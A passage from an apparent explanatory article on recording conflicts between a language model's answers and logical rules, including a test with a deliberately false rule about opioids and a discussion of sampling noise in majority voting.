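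It inferred 712 statements and recorded 92 conflicts, including one for each of 25 opioids that a false rule had classified as non-addictive. The conflicts pointed to the faulty rules, and the logic kept the conflicts from spreading. The run took almost 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. The inference itself needed 4,272 calls to the model, and the consistency check needed more.

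These conflicts were between a set of rules and a model. A broken chain is a conflict among a model's own answers, but the same system could record one. If the model verifies that a poodle is a dog but refutes the claim that a poodle is an animal, and the rules state that every dog is an animal, the record will contain both the inference that a poodle is an animal and the model's refutation of it.

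This record keeps the evidence that a solver would remove, but it does not identify the cause of a conflict. If someone had written the rule that all chairs are furniture, the car seat would produce the same entry as the poodle. Because the record does not resolve the conflict, an application that has to report whether a poodle is an animal still needs a policy for choosing an answer.

Enforced consistency also doesn't remove sampling noise. The medicine example used three samples per question, and if a model gives its usual answer 60% of the time, the majority of three will differ from that answer in 35% of cases. Storing the majority answer permanently then turns a chance result into a fixed verdict. To avoid this, the system could store how many times the model verified and refuted each statement, and keep the verdict fixed only for the length of one argument.
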